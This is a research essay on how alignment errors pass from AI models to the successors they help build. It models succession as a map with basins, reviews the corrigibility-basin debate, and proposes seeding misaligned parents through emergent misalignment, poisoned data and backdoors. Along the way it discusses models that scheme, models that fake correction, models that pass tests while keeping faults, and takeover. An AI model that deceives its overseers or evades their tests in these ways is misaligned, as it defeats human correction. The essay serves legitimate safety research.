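# Starting chains of AI models from misaligned parents to map how alignment changes across generations

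## How alignment may pass from one model to the next

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Most of this work deals with one model at a time, which researchers train, test and correct. But developers now use existing models to build new ones, and a model that writes training data, grades answers or edits training code affects how its successor behaves. If the older model has faults, the new one may inherit some of them. These faults may shrink over generations, because a good model can help catch them, or they may grow. One way to find out is to deliberately give a parent model a fault and track it through the generations that descend from that model.

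AI models already do much of the work of building new models. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes, and Claude agents have taken one alignment research project from hypotheses to results. People still choose the goals, and Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided.

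METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent months with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's work on research and development probably explained most of the gain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), quotes these findings, along with METR's remark that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting staff and much less from fully autonomous work. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), know of no disclosed system that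 sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. People therefore still help make each new model, and any account of what passes from one model to the next has to include them.

### A plot of child error against parent error

Suppose a set of tests can give each model a single number, its *alignment error* x, that measures how far its behaviour is from what its developers intend. Behaviour has many dimensions and a single number leaves out most of them, which will cause problems below. The *succession procedure* is everything that goes into turning one model into the next: generating data, filtering it, training on it, human checks, and any decisions the parent model makes. Developers who repeat one procedure produce a *chain*, a sequence of models in which each comes from the one before.

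For a given procedure, the *succession map*, f, gives the child's expected error, f(x), from the parent's error, x. The error is an expected value because two runs of the same procedure from the same parent will not produce identical children. The random difference between them is *generation noise*.

The map f can be drawn as a curve on a graph with the parent's error on the horizontal axis and the child's error on the vertical axis. The two errors are equal along the diagonal. Children have lower error than their parents where the curve is below the diagonal, and higher error where it is above. An error level where the curve meets the diagonal is a *fixed point*, because the child has the same error as its parent. A fixed point is *stable* if chains that start nearby move towards it.

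An invented example makes this concrete. Let

f(x) = x − x(4 − x)(10 − x)/80

and count x from the fixed point at which the lineage normally settles. Zero then means "the usual place", and the usual place may itself be some way short of flawless behaviour. The curve meets the diagonal at 0, 4 and 10.

| Parent's error | Child's expected error | Movement back towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
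| 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.31 | −0.31 |
| 8 | 8.80 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0 |

If we ignore the noise, we can trace a chain on the graph. Suppose the first parent's error is 3. The curve's height above 3 on the bottom axis is 2.74, which is the child's error. The child is the next parent, so its error has to move from the side axis to the bottom one. A horizontal line from the curve to the diagonal does this, because it meets the diagonal directly above 2.74. A vertical line from there to the curve gives the grandchild's error, 2.42. Repeating these two steps gives 2.06, 1.67, 1.26, 0.88 and 0.57, and the path forms a staircase down to zero. The same procedure with a first parent whose error is 5 gives 5.31, 5.72, 6.25, 6.91 and 7.68, and the error keeps climbing towards 10, where it stays.

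The remaining terms describe features of this drawing. The *local slope* is the steepness of the curve at a fixed point. At zero it is 0.5, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.05 in one generation. Small errors shrink away wherever the slope's absolute value is below 1. At 4 the slope is 1.3, so small departures from 4 grow, which makes 4 an unstable fixed point. The *restoring force* is the amount by which one generation moves a model back towards the fixed point. It equals the gap between the diagonal and the curve, given in the table's last column. In this example, it increases with distance from zero only until a little before 2, then falls to zero at 4. Between 4 and 10, it moves models further from zero.

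A *basin* is the set of starting models whose chains end at a given stable fixed point. Between 0 and 10, models with an error below 4 are in the basin of zero, and models with an error above 4 are in the basin of 10. The boundary at 4 is the *basin edge*. Because the fixed point at 10 is also stable, a lineage that reaches it reproduces its bad behaviour as dependably as the lineage at zero reproduces its good behaviour.

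### The basin hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a first model that is aligned enough will help correct its successors. On the plot, the curve would lie below the diagonal over a wide stretch to the right of the fixed point. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the original argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction, but Christiano uses the word broadly to describe an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed and in control, and make sure their AI systems continue to help in these ways.

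An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of its overseer's, the distortion persists, and grows whenever a handover goes slightly wrong. If we plot each child's misalignment against its parent's, the curve for such a lineage lies on the diagonal or just above it, and nothing pulls later generations back towards alignment. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even though its own version of them is inexact. It can want this because even a rough idea of what the overseer wants easily includes the overseer's wish for that idea to improve. A model with somewhat wrong values can therefore push its successor towards better values than its own. This reasoning doesn't depend on which values are wrong or exactly how wrong they are, so it holds for a range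 of somewhat misaligned starting points.

The less a flawed model needs to get right, the wider that neighbourhood is, and Christiano thinks it needs to get very little right. A model can predict that people want the off switch to work, or that they don't want to be lied to, without knowing their preferences in detail, and judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the plan. Christiano contrasts two pictures of AI systems designing AI systems, one of a walk along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and one of a walk along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides turn a straying walker back.

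*Corrigibility* grants that some "small" changes in the space of possible minds would still take an agent out of the basin of corrigible agents. Christiano sees the designers' task as keeping likely successors in the part of the space that looks like a ravine. He gives the example of an agent that nearly shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. A slight difference in values is enough to make that agent and its overseer adversaries. Such an agent could get the same low error on a set of tests as a genuinely corrigible one and yet belong to a different basin, so a plot of that one number would not show the difference. A reader of a later essay on the subject made the more general point that the basin may be very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others.

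Ryan Greenblatt extended the idea in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). The essay is about a future in which people hand over to AIs nearly all the work of building and aligning successor systems, handling outside risks and making strategic decisions. Besides being corrigible, the AIs would need the competence and judgement to avoid disastrous choices, and these qualities too would have to improve from one generation to the next. An AI is in what Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference" if it would make sure that the AIs it creates are more aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation than it is, with no takeover or catastrophe along the way.

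Greenblatt says it is unclear how the basin works, how easily one ends up in it and "whether this is real", but is fairly confident that something like it exists. Greenblatt thinks the more plausible worry is that the basin is very hard to reach. Given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, Greenblatt tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that the AIs manage the risks. This estimate assumes that scheming, meaning AIs secretly working against their developers, has been dealt with separately.

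Greenblatt also introduces a quantity that the drawing leaves out. Staying in the basin takes work beyond making models more capable, and the essay calls the ratio of this extra work to the capability work a tax. The extra work could be negligible, or it could be ten times the capability work. In the terms used here, it is part of the succession procedure, so a developer who cuts it to save time has a different map from one who doesn't, and perhaps a nearer basin edge.

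### Objections and replies

Even if the basin exists, it may be centred on the wrong values. Wei Dai, in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), pointed out that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may overrate a contemporary ideology, or surround themselves with advisers who agree with them. A corrigible AI would then steer its successors towards those mistaken values. For the outcome to be good, people and AI together would need a second broad basin, around the values that the overseers would hold if they were not mistaken. Dai adds that if this second basin exists, approaches that try to teach an AI human values directly would also benefit from it, so corrigibility would have less of an advantage over them. On the plot, this objection concerns where the fixed point lies. Measuring f cannot settle it, because alignment error is measured against the developers'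 intentions, whether or not those are mistaken.

The most thorough criticism of the basin picture itself is *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay from December 2025. Its analogy is a builder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but promises the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon expose leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. The tests then come back clean, but most of the difficulty remains because a lake has no storm waves or salt. More testing on the lake won't reveal the remaining problems, so the builder needs a theory of how the sea differs from the lake.

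A habit that looked like good behaviour may not survive once an AI has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train against any bad behaviour they notice, but when it disappears they cannot tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. The AI's help does not solve this problem, according to the essay, because before a change is made the AI can only guess at its effects, just as the researchers do. The essay's author considers the iterative approach nearly certain to fail.

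This objection points to two separate problems with the plot. The measured error may fall to zero while an unmeasured part passes down the chain unchanged. The map may also change as models grow more capable, so that a basin found with weaker models is missing with stronger ones. The alignment researcher Max Harms raised a related worry, that the overseer of a superintelligence would be like a preschooler vetting an adult's plans. *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026) argues in response that a corrigible AI would grow fairly naturally into one that approximately shares its overseers' values.

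The best reply to the December essay, posted in the discussion beneath it, argued that convergence requires people and AI together to remove more error in each generation than they add, on average. They don't have to foresee every fault. A more capable AI can do more of this work, provided that its help is trustworthy enough once people have examined it. Another commenter suggested how this might happen in practice: a model could run into a problem as conditions start to change and flag it before it takes hold. The essay's author agreed that some changes come gradually enough to report, such as a model's growing awareness that it knows more than its overseer, but expects most to be sudden. The author rejected the argument about net progress, answering that self-correcting errors were never the important ones.

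That reply improves on the ravine analogy because measurements could prove it false. Net progress means that f(x) is smaller than x, and researchers can check this for any fault they can plant in a parent and score in its child. The essay's argument still applies to faults that no test detects and to models far more capable than the ones in the experiment.

Nobody in this exchange says how much misalignment, or what kinds, a first model could have and still have its descendants corrected. Christiano asks for a first model that is "close enough", and Greenblatt's 90% estimate is conditional on a good start. The first model would need much more care if the basin's edge were 0.4 from the fixed point than if it were 4, but observing a lineage that never strays far from that point wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

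## What a lineage near its fixed point can reveal

The record of a lineage that stays close to its fixed point can show that the lineage corrects small slips, but it holds almost no evidence about large ones. A Taylor expansion shows why. Near a fixed point at zero, any smooth succession map has the form

f(x) = f′(0)x + ½f″(0)x² + ⅙f‴(0)x³ + …

The coefficient f′(0) is the local slope, and the later terms bend the curve. A curve that starts out below the diagonal must bend upward to reach it again and produce a basin edge. But if a lineage's errors are around 0.06, then x² is about 0.004 and x³ about 0.0002, so the children's scores reflect the slope but almost none of the bending.

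### Two maps with the same slope

In the cubic map f(x) = 0.6x + 0.4x³, x is a parent's error relative to the usual level, and f(x) is its child's. The map has a stable fixed point at 0 and basin edges at 1 and −1, with negative values meaning less error than usual. A parent at 0.9 has a child at about 0.83, and later generations keep moving back toward 0. A parent at 1.1 has a child at about 1.19, and its descendants get steadily worse. The straight map f(x) = 0.6x has no edge, so a chain returns to 0 from any starting point. A developer would want to know which of the two maps applies.

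Let the generation noise have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases.

| Parent's error | Child, straight map | Child, cubic map | Gap | Gap in noise deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.0376 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.266 | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.205 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 8.0 |

An undisturbed lineage spends its time in the top row. Each generation keeps 0.6 of its parent's error and adds fresh noise with standard deviation 0.05, so once the chain has settled, its variance v satisfies v = 0.36v + 0.05². This gives v = 0.0039 and a standard deviation s of 0.0625. The cubic term is too small near the fixed point to change this noticeably. The edge is 16s away.

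How many generations would it take to tell the maps apart? Write x′ for the child's error and fit x′ = ax + cx³ to n generations by least squares. The straight map has c = 0 and the cubic map has c = 0.4, so everything depends on the standard error of c, which is the typical size of the mistake in estimating it. To find it, divide the noise by √n times the standard deviation of whatever part of x³ a multiple of x cannot imitate. For a bell-shaped spread of errors, the averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are s², 3s⁴ and 15s⁶. The best imitation of x³ is then 3s²x, which accounts for 9s⁶ of the 15s⁶ and leaves 6s⁶. The square root of that, √6·s³, is 0.000598, so

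standard error of c = 0.05 / (0.000598√n) ≈ 83.6/√n.

For 0.4 to be two standard errors from zero, √n has to be 418, so n has to be about 175,000. A developer who finished a new model every week would need more than three thousand years to produce that many.

When the developer's work is more consistent, the lineage's record provides less information about the basin edge. If the developer halves the generation noise, the spread s also halves and s³ falls to an eighth. The standard error therefore becomes four times as large, and the experiment needs sixteen times as many generations, or about 2.8 million.

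Suppose researchers start a single generation at x = 0.8 by using a *seeded model* as the parent, meaning a model they have deliberately given a measured amount of some fault. The straight map predicts a child at 0.48 and the cubic map predicts one at 0.685. The difference of 0.205 is about four standard deviations of the noise, so one child is enough to choose between the maps. If the slope is already known, that child gives as much information about c as 293,000 undisturbed generations.

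Fitting a straight line to an undisturbed chain gives the slope with a standard error of 0.8/√n, or 0.08 after a hundred generations. At x = 0.8, this adds another 0.064 of uncertainty to the straight map's prediction. The gap is then about 2.5 combined deviations, which is weaker evidence. Researchers can remove the dependence on the slope by training ten children from parents at 0.4 and ten from parents at 0.8. Any straight line through zero is twice as high at 0.8 as at 0.4, whereas the cubic map overshoots that doubling by 0.154, with an uncertainty of 0.035. Twenty generations can therefore distinguish the two maps, which 175,000 could barely do. This assumes that researchers can plant a fault of the right size and that it behaves like a natural one.

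A hundred undisturbed generations give an estimate of the slope, the level of the fixed point to within about 0.0125, and the noise to within about 7%. A slope of 0.6 means that an ordinary slip loses half its size in less than a generation and a half. The slope estimate needs care, though, because test scores are themselves noisy. If the tests add a random error of 0.05 to each score, a straight-line fit to the undisturbed chain gives a slope of about 0.37 instead of 0.6, and the lineage looks better at correcting itself than it is. The same test error matters far less for a model at 0.8.

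The figure of 175,000 also depends on the shape of the curve. A map with a squared term, 0.6x + 0.4x², also has its edge at 1, but about 2,050 undisturbed generations would be enough to detect its bend at two standard errors. A map could also follow 0.6x exactly up to x = 0.5 and then climb with a slope of 1.4, for example if a data filter works well until the parent's faults pass some threshold. Its edge is again at 1, but the derivatives at zero give no information about that edge, and a chain with a spread of 0.0625 rises above 0.5 less than once in a quadrillion generations. The calculation for the cubic map was optimistic because it assumed the researchers already knew that the curve was a line plus a cube.

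### What engineers do about it

Engineers have had this problem for decades in system identification, the study of fitting models to a system's inputs and outputs. The engineer chooses what to feed into the system, which might be an aircraft wing on a shaker or a pair of water tanks. According to *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (Aguirre, 2019), the basic limit is that the model will most likely lack any feature of the system that never shows up in the data.

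The right experiment therefore depends on what the engineer wants to learn. For a linear model, Aguirre recommends small inputs around one operating point, so that the system's nonlinear behaviour stays out of the data. A nonlinear model needs inputs that vary widely. An undisturbed lineage is a decent experiment for fitting a linear model near its fixed point, but its developer wants to know how alignment changes over a wider range.

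Aguirre points out that wide swings can be difficult and unsafe. The same is true of badly misaligned models. One common solution is to run several small tests at different operating points that together cover the region of interest, though this makes the experiment longer. For a lineage, that would mean seeding models with a range of starting errors and training a few children from each. Aguirre also advises people who have only historical records to search them for stretches where the system happened to be disturbed. If a developer once produced a distinctly bad model and built the next one from it, that single episode is better evidence about the basin than all the uneventful generations before and after it.

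How much data can reveal about a system depends on how far the system's state moves, and varying the input does not guarantee that it moves far. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, demonstrated this on a forced Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system whose spring changes stiffness as it stretches. They fitted a flexible model to one portion of the data and tested it on two others. The inputs in both tests had nearly the same maximum size and the same mix of frequencies, but one drove the oscillator into states that the fitting data had not covered, and the errors there were much larger. By the same reasoning, a developer who varies the training data, prompts or random seeds between generations hasn't tested the basin unless the alignment error itself moved.

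Even a straight-line summary changes with the range of the data. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) fits lines to a single curved function using three kinds of input. Inputs bunched around zero give a line that fits well near zero, while a sine wave, which spends most of its time near its extremes, gives a line that fits better there and worse in the middle. For the cubic map, a line fitted to an undisturbed chain has a slope of 0.605, but the slope is about 0.75 if the starting errors are spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8. Each slope is correct for its own range, so the slope of a lineage means little unless one also knows the range the lineage covered.

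Staying close to the fixed point can fail even at the one thing it ought to be good for. Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* when it is varied enough to separate the effects they want to estimate. In a linear system, such an input guarantees that the data are informative. De Persis and Tesi (2021), in *Designing Experiments for Data-Driven Control of Nonlinear Systems*, showed that the guarantee breaks down for nonlinear systems, however small the experiment. Their example is

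x(k+1) = x(k)² + u(k),

where x is the state and u is the input. Start at x = 0.1 and apply the inputs 0.1, 0.11 and 0.1221. At the first step the state is 0.1. At the next it is 0.1² + 0.1 = 0.11, and then 0.11² + 0.11 = 0.1221. The state equals the input every time, so no analysis of these data can separate what the state did from what the input did. The input is persistently exciting, and the same construction works with a starting value of 0.001 or anything smaller.

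Scaling the experiment down fixes this. If the engineer halves the starting state and all three inputs, the states become 0.05, 0.0525 and 0.0578 while the inputs are 0.05, 0.055 and 0.0611, so the two sequences no longer match. De Persis and Tesi prove that a small enough scaling always works when the linearised system is controllable, because the nonlinear part shrinks faster than the linear part. But determining how small the scaling must be requires some knowledge of the nonlinearity. The result is also modest, because the controller stabilises the system close to its equilibrium, which requires only the linear part of the dynamics.

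The same problem arises in AI development if u is the corrective effort that people put into each generation. Developers put in more effort when the last model was worse, so effort and error rise and fall together. If they do so closely enough, we cannot tell from the record whether the lineage corrects itself or people correct it. The two explanations imply different outcomes when people reduce their effort, which is the situation the basin hypothesis is about. Telling them apart requires varying the effort for reasons unrelated to the error, or changing the error while holding the effort fixed.

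### Could a flexible model fill in the rest?

A machine-learning researcher might object that this assumes crude fitting methods. They might propose fitting a neural network to a large amount of data from the lineage so that it learns the underlying rule, then running it from a starting point the lineage never visited. They could point to Newton's laws, which came from limited observations and apply well beyond them.

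*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) works out when this can succeed. It covers systems with several *attractors*, which are states or patterns of motion on which the system settles. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point. Each attractor has its own basin, the set of starting states that lead to it. Whether a model that perfectly reproduces the behaviour in one basin must also be right about another depends on what the modeller knew beforehand.

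If the modeller has a finite list of candidate terms and the true equations use only terms from that list, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to recover the equations, because only the coefficients are unknown and they are the same everywhere. The exception is a trajectory on which some combination of the listed terms is always zero, because adding any multiple of that combination to the equations doesn't change the fit. Göring and colleagues show a system with two closed loops, where a standard method recovered the equations from the inner loop but not from the outer one, on which such a combination is always zero. De Persis and Tesi's experiment has the same problem, since x − u is zero at every step.

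The theorem establishes that the data determine the edge in principle, but not how much data is needed to find it. The cubic map illustrates this. Without noise, and if we know the map is a line plus a cube, two generations starting from different points on the same side of zero would give both coefficients exactly, and therefore the edge, even if both points were very close to zero. With noise of 0.05, the same task takes 175,000 generations.

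The problem is worse without a list of terms. If the modeller allows any smooth law of motion, as a large neural network approximately does, then infinitely many laws fit the observed basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere. One can construct such a law by altering the true one only in a region that no observed trajectory enters. The fit stays the same by any measure, and more data from the same basin would not change it. The map that turned upwards at 0.5 is an example, once its corner is rounded off to make it smooth. A lineage near its fixed point provides even less information than the theorem assumes, because it covers only a small patch of one basin. Data from the whole basin of zero would at least show the curve rising to meet the diagonal.

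Training can fail to pick the right law out of the infinitely many that fit the data. Göring and colleagues tested this on an undriven Duffing system with two resting points. They trained each of three leading reconstruction methods fifty times, using four trajectories from one basin. The models matched those trajectories but failed in the other basin. The networks did not lack capacity, since the same kinds of network could represent both basins when given data from both.

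Two further experiments suggest that ordinary training works against learning a basin that the data don't cover. The researchers took twenty networks that already modeled both basins correctly and trained them further on data from one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. They also examined one type of network before any training and found that, with the usual starting weights, every network had a single resting point to which everything returned. This bias matters because a single basin is the reassuring answer. If someone fits a network to a well-behaved lineage and finds no basin edge, that result may come from the network's starting weights.

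### Predictions of unseen attractors

Some published attempts have nevertheless succeeded, most of them with *reservoir computers*. A standard reservoir computer is a fixed, randomly wired network. Researchers feed it observed data and fit only a linear output layer, which predicts the next value from the network's activity. They then feed the predictions back in as input so that the network runs on its own. A newer variant, next-generation reservoir computing, replaces the random network with a chosen list of nonlinear functions of the last few observations.

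Gauthier, Fischer and Röhm (2022), in *Learning unseen coexisting attractors*, applied the newer variant to a system of four equations with three attractors. They trained it on 6,000 points from a run that settled on one of them, a doughnut-shaped pattern. When they restarted the model elsewhere, it produced the other two attractors, both chaotic, and accurately mapped a section of the basins. This result seems to support the objection, but the model was given the correct list of functions. Gauthier and colleagues chose constant, linear and quadratic functions because the true equations contain only those terms.

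How much of the success depended on the list became clear in Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*. Their test system is an iron bob that swings above three magnets and ends up over one of them. When they gave the newer variant the exact formulas for the magnetic forces, one trajectory was enough to map all three basins with 85% accuracy, and finer time steps raised this above 98%. They then tried other lists:

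- With general-purpose polynomials, most of the simulated bobs flew off to infinity.
- With 1,000 functions of roughly the right shape, centred at random positions, the model got 53.4% of the basins right. Guessing gets 33.3%.
- With the exact formulas but the magnets displaced by about 1% of the distance between them, accuracy fell from almost 100% to below 50%.

All the models fit their training data excellently. Yet some predicted the wrong magnet from a starting point in their own training set, because small errors accumulate once a model runs on its own output. Zhang and Cornelius also tried standard reservoir computers, which needed to see almost the whole swing before they could predict the right magnet, too late for the forecast to be useful. The pendulum is a hard case because its basins are finely interwoven, unlike those of a map on a single scale. But the lists were tested on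 the same pendulum, so its difficulty does not explain the contrast between them.

Zhang later co-wrote the paper with the best evidence on the other side, *Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025). It trained standard reservoir computers on a two-basin Duffing system without giving them a list of terms. Ten trajectories from one basin were enough for a 75-node network to find the resting point in the other basin and to assign most starting points correctly, except near the boundary. On the three-magnet pendulum, a larger network trained on data from one basin picked the right magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet.

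These results show that black-box methods can sometimes reach an unseen basin. This is consistent with the theorem, under which some of the laws that fit the data will be correct elsewhere. Norton and colleagues say that one part of the state space does not determine another, so the method must have some built-in bias that helps. They suggest that their fitting method favours simple solutions and that the true system happens to be simple.

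The most useful finding for lineages is that the method's accuracy depended on how widely the starting points of the training runs were spread. The resting points of the Duffing system are 3.16 units from the centre. The method worked when the researchers drew starting points from a square reaching 10 units out in each direction. It made more mistakes when the square reached 8 or 6 units, and at 4 units it missed the second resting point and produced a false one at about 1.11. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range did not help much.

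The Duffing equations suggest why. A system released at rest 10 units from the centre has enough energy to run through both wells before friction traps it in one, so its trajectory samples the forces on both sides. Released at rest 4 units out, it can't cross the hump between the wells. No training run ended in the unseen basin, but the successful runs had passed through much of the relevant region. An undisturbed lineage is like a system released a fraction of a unit from its resting point.

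An attractor is *hidden* if no start close to any resting point leads to it, so anyone who explores only around resting points will miss it. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, trained reservoirs on a system that has a hidden chaotic attractor and no resting points. Some of the trained models predicted the short run well and matched the long-run statistics, yet had resting points that the real system lacks. In the case they examined, extra training trajectories moved the false resting point without removing it. They removed it by changing one of the reservoir's own equations to make resting points impossible whatever the data, which meant building in something they already knew about the system. Good predictions of the next generation, or of the lineage's usual spread, therefore do not show that a fitted succession map has the right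 number of basins.

### When extrapolation would be legitimate

Schoukens and Ljung advise avoiding extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight supplies the form of the curve. Several kinds of comparable insight might supply the form of a succession map, and they would support different conclusions.

A correct and complete list of the terms in the map would help most. If a theory of training established that the map is a linear term plus a cubic term, measurements at moderate errors would determine both coefficients, and the edge could be calculated from them. Zhang and Cornelius's 1% experiment gives reason to worry that a nearly correct list would not be enough. Listing every conceivable term doesn't help either, because many combinations would then fit the measurements equally well.

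A limit on how sharply the map can bend would be weaker but still valuable. If we knew that the second derivative never exceeds some number C, then with a slope of 0.6 at zero, the child's error could be at most 0.6x + Cx²/2. This stays below the diagonal until x = 0.8/C, so no edge can be nearer than that. For the cubic map, C is 2.4 between zero and the edge, so the limit rules out an edge only below 0.33, although the real edge is at 1. This bound is cautious but valid, and it would make the slope measured from the undisturbed lineage much more useful. If we knew that the map never bends upwards, the slope alone would rule out an edge on that side. But an edge exists only because the curve bends upwards, so this assumption comes close to assuming the answer.

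*Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (Chen and Inubushi, 2026) gives an error bound with the same kind of condition. Chen and Inubushi trained a reservoir computer on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, at parameter settings of 23 and 24, using only runs that settled to rest. They then extrapolated from the difference between the two fits to predict the chaotic motion at settings from 25 to 28. The predictions were good, though the mismatch grew about 25-fold between 25 and 28. The bound requires the ideal fit to change smoothly with the parameter, and it loosens as the setting moves further from the training settings and as the fit's dependence on the parameter becomes more curved. For a lineage, this would correspond to extrapolating to a changed succession procedure rather than to an unvisited basin under the same procedure.

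Chen and Inubushi also discuss *analytic* functions, which equal their own Taylor series around every point. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on any interval must agree everywhere, so an analytic succession map would be fully determined by its behaviour near zero. The argument requires knowing that behaviour exactly, which generation noise prevents, and Chen and Inubushi call the argument's relevance to finite data conjectural. There is also little reason to expect a succession map to be analytic, since filters have cut-offs and a parent model that detects it is under evaluation may change its behaviour abruptly.

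General knowledge about a class of systems can help too. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) traces earlier failures to forecast behavior beyond tipping points to a mismatch between what the models assumed and how physical systems typically behave. The corrected methods accurately predict new regimes without any data from those regimes. Physicists have studied many systems and know what is typical, but succession procedures have no comparable stock of cases, and the first ones will have to come from experiments that cover a wide range of errors.

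Researchers could gain some of the missing knowledge by measuring each part of a procedure separately. For example, if a successor picks up its faults from bad training examples that the filter misses, they can give the filter batches in which 1%, 10% or 50% of the examples are bad and count how many of the bad ones get through, without training a successor. If the miss rate jumps at some point, that would be a good reason to expect the map to bend upwards there. But they would still have to know how the parts combine. One of those parts is the parent model's own work in writing the data, grading the answers or choosing the filter, and they can't learn how a badly misaligned parent would do that work by testing a well-aligned one.

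## Making misaligned starting models

A well-behaved lineage does not produce badly misaligned parents, so researchers have to make them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which tests how a family of training methods changes misaligned models, gives another reason to make them, which is that when misalignment arises naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about the model and struggle to control other influences on it. Researchers who plant a fault at least have a record of what they put in. Ideally, seeding would add a chosen amount of alignment error and leave the rest of the model unchanged, but real methods do neither cleanly.

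### Displacing the parent without changing the procedure

A succession map describes one succession procedure, so researchers who want a new point on it have to change only the parent. Adding bad examples to the child's training data also makes the child worse, but it changes the procedure, so the result is a point on a different map. Suppose a parent at 0 normally produces a child at 0, and poisoned data moves that child to 0.3. The researchers have found a new procedure with f(0) = 0.3, but they still don't know what the original procedure does with a parent at 0.3.

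Researchers can easily change the procedure by accident. For example, a filter may throw out most of what a misaligned parent writes and leave too little to train on. If the researchers then loosen the filter for that parent, its children come from a different procedure than the children of aligned parents. They can avoid this by setting one rule for such cases in advance and applying it to every parent.

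How to make a parent misaligned also depends on what passes between generations. In a *restarted chain*, researchers train every generation from the same original model, and only data passes from parent to child. In a *continued chain*, they train each generation onward from its parent's weights, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes giving a parent its trait through a standing instruction in one experiment and through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, in another. An instruction is enough for a restarted chain in which the parent only writes data. In a continued chain, an instruction would not change the weights that the child inherits.

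Any fine-tuning changes a model, so the comparison parent should be fine-tuned too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a benign twin with the same prompts but good answers, and training on the twins produced almost no misalignment. In a succession experiment, the proper baseline would be the children of a parent trained on the benign twin.

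Domingues and colleagues also offer a way to express the displacement itself. If a behaviour appears in a share r of answers before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they compute

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the fraction of the available room that the model has moved. A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers has Δ = 0.5.

### Bad training data in measured doses

Many experiments use *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model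 gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it.

An obvious way to control how misaligned a starting model becomes is to vary the share of bad examples in its training data. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), did this while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. A 25% share of subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause misalignment, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples to cause mild misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested the resulting models on the standard questions, both with and without an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data.

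| Model and test | Misaligned answers at 20% insecure code | At 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard questions | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python format | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, standard questions | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python format | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o scored 20% on the standard questions after training on insecure code alone, so nearly the whole range of scores on that test lies between a 90% dose and a 100% dose. In the Python format, most of the change comes below a 20% dose. A researcher who wants a GPT-4o parent midway between the lowest and highest scores on either test therefore has only a very narrow range of doses to choose from.

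More bad data can produce less misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some individual questions peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then declined. They trained six models at each of three shares to rule out noise. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. With a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned examples and almost absent when every example was poisoned. This may be because a model needs clean examples to learn to link the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general.

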